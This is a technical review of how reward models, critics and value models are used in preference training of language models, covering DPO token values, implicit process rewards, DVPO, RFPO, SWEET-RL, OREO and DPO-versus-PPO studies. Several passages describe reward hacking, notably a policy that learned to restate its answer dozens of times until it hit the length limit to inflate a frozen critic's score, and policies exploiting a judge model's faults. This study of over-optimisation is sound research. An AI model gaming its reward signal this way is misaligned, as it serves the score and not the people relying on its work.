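A reward model scores finished responses and a critic scores unfinished ones, so a single model that did both well could replace the pair. Some researchers start from a model trained on finished responses and extract values for unfinished ones. Others start from a critic and use its prediction at the last token as the reward.

### Reading values from a DPO policy

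The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, while a PPO critic predicts a value at every token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives DPO token by token. The loss stays the same, but the new derivation shows that a perfectly trained DPO policy contains a value for every prefix.

Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and s′ the text with that token added. The soft value of a prefix, V_soft(s), is the best achievable future reward minus penalty from that point. The optimal policy has the same form as before, applied to one token instead of a whole response:

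π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)) / β)

Taking logarithms gives

β log(π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

The left-hand side is the token's share of the implicit reward. The right-hand side is the temporal-difference error from PPO, with soft values in place of the critic's predictions. When we add up the equation over all the tokens in a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the prompt's soft value. As in the original derivation, the prompt's value also cancels when the loss compares two responses.

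In the three-response example with β = 1, the soft value is 1.027 at the prompt and 1.523 after the opening token that B and C share.

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio | Reward plus change in soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token of B and C | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.496 | 1.523 − 1.027 |
| Continuation to B | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.523 | 1 − 1.523 |
| Continuation to C | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.477 | 2 − 1.523 |
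| Opening token of A | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 − 1.027 |

The running total of the log ratios shows how far the soft value has moved since the prompt, so a DPO policy can act as a critic, up to one unknown constant per prompt. However, its values are soft values. After the shared token, the soft value is 1.523, whereas a PPO critic for the reference model should predict 1.4.

The derivation assumes that labellers compare total rewards according to the Bradley-Terry model and that each new state depends only on the chosen token. When a user or a tool replies in the middle of a conversation, the reply also changes the value, but the policy's log ratios don't include that change. The derivation also assumes that the policy is optimal for the true reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that every language model is optimal for some reward function, so even a badly trained policy contains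 a consistent set of values, but for the wrong rewards.

Their evidence that real DPO policies learn useful token values is mostly qualitative. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In a summary about a job offer, they changed a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere.

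They also tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most likely ones. If the policy is optimal, searching for likely text is equivalent to searching for high reward plus future value. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation. Beam search can also improve the output of models that had no preference training, so the gain is weak evidence for the value interpretation.

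Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that, in GRPO and other methods without a critic, the gradients flowing back through the policy's attention layers approximate how expected reward changes with the model's earlier internal states. This may help explain why such methods work, but it gives developers only a direction of change, not a value that could serve as a baseline or a reward.

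### Process rewards without step labels

Token values would be most useful for long solutions, where a process reward model normally needs a label for every step. Math-Shepherd produces these labels automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, that takes 80 extra samples per problem.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, need only a right-or-wrong label for the whole solution. They define the reward model's score as β log(π / π_ref), where π is the language model they train, and fit this score to the labels. A step's reward is then the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The running total after a prefix satisfies

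running total = β log E_ref[exp(final score / β)]

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model could finish the response. This is the soft value of the prefix under the model's own scores.

The equation holds for any pair of language models, trained or not. The exponential of the final score divided by β is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response, and averaging it over the reference model's continuations gives the ratio for the prefix. The equation therefore guarantees that partial scores agree with final scores, but not that either is accurate. Yuan, Li and colleagues also argue that the soft average could be more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels because it lies between an overestimate and an underestimate, but this doesn't follow, since a number between the two can still be far from the truth.

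To test the method, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. The trained model then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems, generated by three other policies or copies of its starting model, by picking the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. They also had the trained model solve problems itself. The table includes Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), another loss that uses implicit rewards.

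| Loss used to train the implicit reward model | Accuracy when choosing among solutions | Accuracy when solving problems itself |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |

Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% with the same training problems, and the best existing open process reward models reached 49.1%. The cross-entropy version needed 38.8 times less computation than Math-Shepherd for data collection and training. It can learn from one solution per problem because it doesn't need pairs. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version did not improve it.

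The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a model close to the optimal policy for correct answers should solve more problems than it did before DPO. The trained model ranked solutions better but solved little more than half as many problems as before. This fits the weakness of the DPO loss, which can separate correct from incorrect solutions while moving probability to text outside the dataset. The result also casts doubt on treating the partial scores as values, because the soft average includes those unseen continuations, and the model could choose the right solution more often without scoring each step correctly.

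Another concern is that implicit rewards generalise less well to new text, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes to their greater reliance on the particular tokens in the training responses. A reward model with a separate scoring layer relies more on the language model's internal representation of the text, so changes in wording affect it less.

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses implicit process rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy generates solutions, and a checker scores the answers. The implicit reward model trains on these scores, then assigns a reward to every token. PRIME adds these token rewards to the checker's reward and uses a leave-one-out average as the baseline. The reward model therefore adapts to the policy's new solutions, but it needs a checker throughout training.

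PRIME raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 points, though much of this gain came from reinforcement learning itself. RLOO trained on the checker's rewards alone needed 2.5 times as many steps as PRIME to reach the same training reward. Cui and others also tried using the implicit model as a critic, but it worked better as a source of rewards.

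*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels. These methods include ones that estimate step labels from the final outcome and train an ordinary reward model on them, so in this usage not every implicit process reward is a ratio of probabilities.

### Pretraining a value model on preferences

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing both the reward model and the critic in PPO with a value model. The method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), trains this model before reinforcement learning and then freezes it.

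The value model takes a prompt and part of a response and predicts the final reward. It learns from existing responses that have reward scores, or from chosen responses scored 1 and rejected ones scored −1. At the last token, the training target is the response's score. At each earlier token, the target is the model's own prediction at the next token. PPO then uses the frozen model's values as advantages, so it trains only the policy and doesn't need a reward model to score new responses.

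In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences, and the critic then learns from the reward model. Neither step adds human feedback, so Huang and colleagues argue that a value model trained directly on the preferences carries equivalent information. They show formally that the two routes give nearly the same policy gradient if both value estimates are close to the current policy's true values and no new rewards arrive.

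This assumes most of its conclusion, because two estimates close to the same number must be close to each other. The open question is whether a frozen model can stay accurate while the policy changes. In the example, the value after the shared opening token is 1.4 under the reference model and 1.644 under the optimal policy, although the rewards of B and C do not change. New responses add no information about human preferences, but they show how the current policy completes a prefix, which a critic has to learn.

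Huang and colleagues propose addressing this by also giving the value model sample answers from the policy it evaluates. However, the training examples they describe contain only a prompt, a response and a reward, and they later call the model policy-agnostic. A model trained on such examples predicts average outcomes across the models that produced the dataset's responses.

DVPO's value model can still score responses well. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better response, the 8-billion-parameter value model averaged 75.5% over four categories, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 73.3%. The value model did better on difficult chat and reasoning, and worse on easy chat and safety. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it ranked the better response higher 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a PPO critic. The comparison with PPO gives DVPO an advantage,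 because PPO doesn't train its critic to rank other models' responses.

The main experiments started from instruction-tuned models. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, and AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.6% | 17.1% | 20.6% | 34.4% |
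| DPO | 16.3% | 26.8% | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 27.2% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 19.4% | 19.6% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| DVPO | 24.7% | 27.4% | 39.2% | 42.6% |

DVPO had the highest score in every column. In a second set of experiments, which began from base models fine-tuned on part of UltraFeedback, its lead over PPO with Llama 3 8B shrank to 0.1 points on Arena-Hard and 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2. The results show that a frozen value model can guide a short RLHF run, but not that it would stay accurate over a long one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot.

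The reported savings over PPO differ between versions of the paper. The first version, titled *Lean and Mean*, claimed 40% less GPU memory and 35% less training time. The revised version, the source of all the results above, claims 30–40% less memory and 30–45% less time in its introduction. In its measurements, DVPO saved 23.4% in memory and 31.7% in time per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 33.6% and 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, DVPO used 6% less memory and 17% less time than GRPO, which also trains only one model.

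### Using a critic as the reward

Reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO) also freezes a critic, but only after training it alongside a policy on checked answers. Li, Li and colleagues (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026) train the critic with λ = 1 and rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so it learns to predict the probability of success. Its prediction at the last token can then replace the checker.

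The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy and a critic with ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 800 updates on mathematics and 563,200 checked responses.
2. Freeze the critic. They kept the critic from update 800 and continued with the policy from update 700.
3. Calibrate the critic's final scores on 512 new responses from that policy, using the checker one last time.
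4. Continue PPO with the calibrated score as the reward and the same critic's earlier predictions as the baseline.

Calibration corrects a bias against long responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower scores. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy's responses became 73% shorter within 100 updates, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

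Li and colleagues measure how scores vary with length separately for correct and incorrect responses, then average the two patterns and subtract the result from the scores. Measuring each group separately preserves the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often. Responses with a corrected score above 0.5215 get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This threshold makes the share of rewarded responses equal the share the checker marked correct, 53.5%. These rewards agreed with the checker on 93.4% of the calibration responses, though the same responses were used to set the threshold.

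RFPO was compared with PPO, which used a checker and a trainable critic. Both started from the same policy, which averaged 40.0% on four benchmarks. After 300 more updates, RFPO averaged 41.1% and PPO averaged 41.8%. Li and colleagues describe this as parity, but PPO gained only 1.8 points, so a worse reward would be hard to detect in this test.

### Where the 19% saving comes from

The critic can score a response that reaches the length limit without an answer. To test this, Li and colleagues lowered the limit from 5,120 tokens to 4,096, which left about half of RFPO's responses unfinished. RFPO averaged 47.6% on validation problems during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO with the same limit. RFPO used 264 GPU-hours for 300 updates, 19% fewer than PPO's 327.

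The saving comes from not training the critic, which cut 134 seconds from each update, while RFPO's longer responses added 27 seconds of generation. Both runs had the same length limit, so the figure doesn't measure a saving from stopping responses early. PPO with the 5,120-token limit did slightly better than either run, at 48.3%, but took 388 GPU-hours.

The figure also leaves out the 939 GPU-hours used for the first 800 updates, including validation. Those updates produced the starting policy as well as the critic, so not all of that compute is extra. If they had produced only the critic, developers would need about 15 runs at the shorter limit to save as many GPU-hours. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses to every prompt, so they could also have used a group average with the checker's rewards instead of a critic. They do not report that comparison, which would be a more demanding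 test of RFPO's compute use.

Scoring unfinished responses has limits. After 256 tokens, the critic's scores already predicted which problems the policy would solve, but they ranked different attempts at the same problem close to chance. At 4,096 tokens, they ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 84% of the time. This supports the suspicion from the VinePPO experiments that a critic can perform well just by recognising hard problems. When Li and colleagues cut the response limit to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished at first. Training raised the share of correct answers under that limit, but validation accuracy when responses had room to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

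### Why the continuous reward gained and then lost ground

Turning scores into 0 or 1 discards the critic's confidence, so Li and colleagues also tried the corrected score itself as the reward, with length corrections of different strengths. They measured strength as the spread of the correction relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The accuracy figures are for the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

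| Strength of length correction | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

The version with the strongest correction peaked above the 25.0% reached by PPO with a checker, then fell below the starting policy. With a continuous reward, the policy can always gain by raising the score further, even when the answer is correct. Shorter responses scored higher without a correction, so the policy shortened its responses. With the strongest correction, it lengthened them until 97% reached the length limit.

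By update 250, the average response in that run stated its answer 68 times, compared with fewer than two at the start. The policy had learned to write responses that the critic scored well but that rarely ended. These responses were not random text, and they did not fool the checker. A threshold removes the incentive to raise a score that already earns a reward of 1, and response length in the thresholded runs stayed within 13% of its starting value.

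Why accuracy rose at first is less clear. The continuous score may have given the policy useful information that the threshold removes, but responses also grew longer, and Li and colleagues can't separate the two effects. The 29.2% peak is also uncertain, because AIME has only 30 problems and the figure is the best of many evaluations. Adjusting for that selection lowers it to 25.7%, still above the 21.4% to 22.7% for the thresholded runs.

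The threshold limits over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. At the start, the critic rewarded about one percentage point more responses than the checker would have, and after 300 updates it rewarded about five points more. Using the checker for a random half of the responses roughly halved this increase among the responses the critic still scored.

### Ranking turns for preference optimisation

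A critic can also choose preference pairs for DPO. This is useful in long conversations, where a label for the whole conversation doesn't show which turn caused success or failure. SWEET-RL (Zhou et al., 2025) trains a model to estimate the advantage of each turn and uses these estimates to choose the pairs.

The training data contain pairs of conversations about the same task, with the more successful one marked as chosen. The advantage of a turn is the average log ratio of its tokens' probabilities under the advantage model, which is being trained, to those under a reference model. A conversation's score is the sum of its turns' advantages, and a Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to score the chosen conversation above the other. Like the privileged critics of *Le Critique*, the advantage model receives the reference solution.

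To train the policy, SWEET-RL samples 16 possible replies at a turn. The advantage model ranks them, and DPO uses replies from the top half as chosen responses and those from the bottom half as rejected ones. The same model thus serves as a reward model when it is trained on comparisons of whole conversations, and as a critic when it scores replies at a single turn.

Zhou and others tested SWEET-RL on ColBench, in which an agent works with a simulated person on programming and web design over several turns. It raised success and win rates by about 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods, and Llama 3.1 8B trained with it matched or exceeded GPT-4o. The results support giving credit to individual turns, though access to the reference solution probably accounts for part of the gain.

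The sum of advantages is only an approximate score for a conversation. When another person is replying, the outcome also depends on how helpful their replies are. A chosen conversation may have succeeded because of a lucky reply, and the loss then credits the agent's turns for that success. With enough conversations this luck should average out, but each label is still noisy.

### Training a policy and a critic on the same equation

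OREO (Wang et al., 2024) trains separate policy and value models on the token-level equation behind DPO. It uses a fixed dataset of solutions, each with a reward, and needs no preference pairs. DRO fits values in a similar way, but only one per prompt rather than one at every prefix.

Adding up the token equation from a prefix to the end of the response gives

V_soft(s) = remaining reward − β · (sum of the remaining log ratios)

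At the optimum, every continuation must give the same value. After the shared opening token in the example, continuing to C gives 2 − 0.477 = 1.523, and continuing to B gives 1 + 0.523 = 1.523. OREO trains the value model and the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. If a continuation receives more reward than the equation predicts, training raises both the value estimate and the policy's probability for the next token.

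OREO reached 52.5% on MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, about 5 points more than supervised fine-tuning. The value model can also guide a search over reasoning steps after training, so developers don't have to discard it as they do a PPO critic. Because the dataset is fixed, errors in its value estimates can bias the result, as in DRO, and OREO must estimate many more values.

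## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning compared on the same reward signal

A fair comparison of preference optimisation and reinforcement learning must give both the same feedback. Otherwise, one method can win because it had better labels or a better reward model. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore treated one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label the data for the offline methods, score new responses for the online methods, and score the finished policies.

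### The NVIDIA experiment

The starting policies were Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. The offline methods trained on responses that the starting policy had written to 120,000 prompts. The online methods sampled four new responses per prompt from the current policy. Both online losses are forms of reward-aware preference optimisation. One uses the KL distance, and the other uses the squared distance and has the same online update as RLOO.

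The table gives each policy's win rate over its starting policy on 1,024 held-out prompts, according to the judge.

| Loss | Responses per prompt | Source of responses | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Offline | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | Offline | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 2 | Offline | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Reward-aware, KL distance | 2 | Offline | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward-aware, KL distance | 4 | Offline | 70.2% | 77.1% |
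| Reward-aware, squared distance | 2 | Offline | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Reward-aware, squared distance | 4 | Offline | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Reward-aware, KL distance | 4 | Online | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Reward-aware, squared distance (RLOO) | 4 | Online | 77.9% | 78.5% |

The effect of online sampling is clearest when the loss and the number of responses stay the same. With the KL distance, online sampling added 8.4 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger one. With the squared distance, it added 17.8 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. The larger model's gains required at most 16,000 prompts, about 13% of the number available to the offline methods.

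At 70B, RLOO did worse than offline DPO despite sampling online. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through training, and the policy moved away from the reference model faster than it did with the KL loss. One likely reason is that RLOO's advantages have no upper limit, whereas the KL loss turns the scores in a group into shares, so no response can have a weight above 1 in the update.

The 8B figures are averages over three runs, and the online KL loss leads DPO by far more than the variation between runs. Each 70B figure comes from a single run, and in a separate experiment the offline KL loss reached 75.9% at 70B, compared with 78.7% in the table. The four-point lead of the online KL loss over DPO at 70B is therefore less certain.

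### When the judge is not available

Developers who rely on human preferences have only a learned reward model to score new responses. To imitate this, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on the judge's preference data and used them instead of the judge for online training.

| Online loss | Reward model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL distance | The judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| KL distance | Learned from preference data | 57.3% | 52.9% |
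| Squared distance (RLOO) | The judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Squared distance (RLOO) | Learned from preference data | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Almost all of the improvement disappeared at 70B, while DPO reached 81.7% using the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model. During online training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. The results in the table are somewhat better than a developer without the judge could expect, because Sun and colleagues used the judge's scores on validation prompts to pick the best checkpoint.

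They recommend online training when a strong reward model or a reliable checker is available, and repeated rounds of offline training when people can label new responses. They also acknowledge that they did not look for the best way to train a reward model, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

Using the judge for the final scores also has a drawback. If a policy learned to exploit the judge's faults, its win rate would rise and the experiment would not expose the problem. The online methods had the most opportunity to do this because they trained on the judge's scores for their own latest responses. Sun and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to measure how well each method optimises a given score. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated too much during training to separate the methods. The experiment therefore ranks methods by the judge's scores, which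 may not match users' preferences.

### Several rounds of training

Sun and colleagues also ran three rounds of offline and online training at 70B with the KL distance. At the start of each round, the latest policy became the reference model, and for offline training it also generated a new dataset, which the judge scored. The second and third rounds each included new prompts.

| Round | Offline, held-out prompts | Online, held-out prompts | Offline, AlpacaEval prompts | Online, AlpacaEval prompts |
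|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

By the third round, the win rates were almost the same. However, differences can be harder to see in win rates as they approach 100%, and the average reward on held-out prompts was still 0.075 higher with online training. This was about half the first-round gap of 0.163.

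Plain DPO's win rate at 8B also rose over three rounds, from 68.0% to 83.0%, above the 78.6% from a single online run. Some of these gains may come from replacing the reference model, which weakens the overall penalty. Some may also come from exploiting the judge, which becomes easier as the policy moves further from where it started.

### Earlier comparisons with PPO

NVIDIA's experiment did not run PPO, so it had no critic. Two studies from 2024 compare DPO with PPO. One of them, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tested both on dialogue and programming, and also included iterative DPO.

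The dialogue experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and scored with a separate reward model. The programming experiments used Code Llama 34B, with test cases in place of a reward model. The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the policy generated 1,000 programs per problem, of which ten were submitted.

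| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, most of PPO's lead over DPO disappeared once DPO trained on fresh samples. When GPT-4 compared the responses directly, PPO beat this iterative DPO 36% of the time, lost 28% and tied the rest.

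The gap between the two methods is larger on the programming tasks, but they did not learn from the same responses. For many APPS problems, none of the starting policy's five samples was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. For CodeContests, the DPO pairs came entirely from the dataset, and the policy trained on them wrote meaningless code. PPO trained only on programs that its own policy wrote. The results are good evidence against running DPO on programs that the policy would not write, but weaker evidence about how the two losses compare.

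PPO also needed careful tuning to outperform iterative DPO. With a batch of 64 and no rescaling of advantages, it lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO's score. Rescaling the advantages raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts one at a time. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which averaged 56.8 across six kinds of ability, including reasoning, coding and safety.

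| What changed | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Preference data, across 14 datasets, with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the same five datasets | 0.7 points higher on average |
| Reward model for PPO, from 13B to 70B | From 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Extra mathematics and coding prompts for PPO | From 62.8 to 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the difference varied by skill. PPO averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, entirely because of one dataset, Chatbot Arena comparisons, where DPO made the policy much less safe. PPO averaged 2.9 points higher on coding, partly because DPO made the policy worse at coding on three of the five datasets. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

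A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Training the 13B reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The 70B reward model mainly helped with grade-school mathematics, raising accuracy from 53% to 58%. When Ivison and colleagues also used prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the starting policy. PPO can use prompts that have no preference labels, but offline DPO can't.

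With Llama 3 8B, DPO reached an average of 64.1, and PPO reached 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. (A sentence in the paper has DPO ahead, but the reported scores show the reverse.)

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the critic. Unlike offline DPO, PPO samples new responses, uses the size of the reward and assigns credit to individual tokens with a critic. NVIDIA's experiment isolates the first of these differences, and iterative DPO partly removes it. Testing the critic would require comparing PPO with an online preference loss, using the same reward model and the same number of samples.

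The critic seems to contribute little in ordinary RLHF, since RLOO beat PPO throughout Ahmadian and colleagues' tests and GRPO beat PPO in three of Huang and colleagues' four comparisons. It may matter more in the programming tasks, where the reward comes at the end of a long response.

### Coverage and the policy's own mistakes

When the online method can get new scores from the true judge, its advantage is easy to explain because each score adds information. The advantage is harder to explain when the reward model is trained on the same preference data that DPO uses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model can only lose information from that data, and sampling from the policy cannot create any.

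One explanation is that online training has better coverage, because the policy generates a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains and the reward model labels them all. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the same squared preference loss (IPO) online and offline, and it needed no critic.

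One experiment used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and had it label four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. The online policy trained on new responses compared by a smaller preference model, which had been trained on the same labels. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

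To test the effect of coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on the same pairs in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but came close to online training on the fourth, the Chatbot Arena data.

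This is good evidence that a broad dataset is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a narrower explanation. The saved pairs contain the mistakes the original policy made at each point in its training. An online policy gets labels for its own mistakes, but a policy that trains on the saved pairs in another order will make different mistakes, which the dataset may not label.

Xu and colleagues saw this problem in a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside the dataset, but PPO kept their probability low because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

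The data that helped offline training most in the DeepMind experiments also support the narrower explanation. The finished online policy generated high-quality pairs, but training the starting policy on them barely improved it. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy. NVIDIA's rounds of offline training follow the same principle, since each round begins with responses from the policy about to be trained.

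Broad coverage may also matter more for larger models and simpler losses. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the better response of each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With the original loss, increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters brought shuffled data much closer to online training on two of the three tasks where they tested larger policies. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly as the policy grew.

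Unlike in NVIDIA's experiment, the learned preference model here was good enough for online training to win. The judge and the learned model both came from Google's T5 family, which may have made the judge's preferences easier to copy. NVIDIA's learned reward models had to copy a 340-billion-parameter judge from a different family. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### When checking is easier than generating

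Swamy and colleagues find most support for another explanation, which applies to problems where checking a response is simpler than producing one. For example, the rules for checking a completed Sudoku are much shorter than a procedure for solving one. A reward model can learn the simple checking rule from a modest number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. DPO searches directly among policies, including many that fit the labels but don't correspond to any simple rule.

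The reward model adds no information to the data, but it favours simple reward functions that fit the labels. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal under one of these functions.

The DeepMind experiments offer some support for this. The preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. But the preference models took both responses as input together, which gave them an advantage over a policy that scores each one separately. A policy's accuracy as a classifier also did not predict how good its responses were, so more accurate ranking alone would not close the gap.

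The explanation also implies that online training should lose its advantage when the judge's preferences are hard to learn. NVIDIA's failed runs with learned reward models fit this prediction, though a poorly trained reward model would have the same effect. The programming results do not test the prediction, because PPO's reward came from test cases, which were almost perfectly accurate and did not have to be learned.

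### When a model cannot represent the best solution

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two routes when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the correct answer. They measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the results are:

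| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The three-response example shows how a limited policy can make DPO worse. Suppose A's reward is −10 instead of 0, β is 1, and the policy cannot distinguish A from B. Its probabilities for A and B therefore stay in the reference model's ratio of 5 to 3, and training can change only the probability of C.

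| Training objective | Probability of A | of B | of C | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.39 |
| DPO with unlimited labels | 0.194 | 0.116 | 0.690 | −1.00 |

DPO leaves A with a probability of almost 20%. Labellers prefer C to A almost every time, but they would do the same if A's reward were −5, so the labels barely reflect how bad A is. They also prefer B to C 26.9% of the time, which stops DPO from raising C further. RLHF uses the average reward of A and B, −5.875, so it avoids both.

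Online DPO gives the same policy as offline DPO in this example, because new samples contain A and B in the same ratio as before. Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases like this, even a specially designed sampling method does not help. But the squared reward-gap loss finds the RLHF solution. It averages the gaps of 12 and 1 in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives 7.875, the difference between C's reward and the average for A and B. The advantage here comes from using the size of the rewards, which a preference loss can also do.

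The KL version of reward-aware preference optimisation has the same solution as DPO in this example. In NVIDIA's experiment, it still beat RLOO, which uses the full size of the rewards. Stable training probably mattered more there than this kind of misspecification.

Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely than reward models to be misspecified. A reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas a DPO policy has to get every token's probability right, so it must also learn the soft values in the token-level derivation of DPO.

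Reinforcement learning does not remove this difficulty, because a PPO policy must learn the same token probabilities, but it does change the data available for learning them. DPO has only the labelled pairs, while PPO can generate and score as many responses as the developer's budget allows.

Shi and colleagues compare how much data a reward model and DPO need on a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The soft value makes the policy's target depend on many more features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most proportional to k log(d) / n, while DPO's is at least proportional to d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

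That result requires a reward model that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many. A practical method has a proven upper limit on its error of √(k log(d) / n). DPO's lower limit applies only when n is at least roughly d², which is a million comparisons in this case. At that size, the practical method's upper limit is 0.0083 and DPO's lower limit is 0.001, so the proof does not establish an advantage for the practical method. Developers also don't normally train reward models to ignore most features.

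Shi and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained versions of GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons. Ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did when data were scarce. In other runs, they weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak, but worse when the reward model was weak. RLHF also gained an advantage when they increased the scale of the rewards, as the example with A at −10 would suggest.

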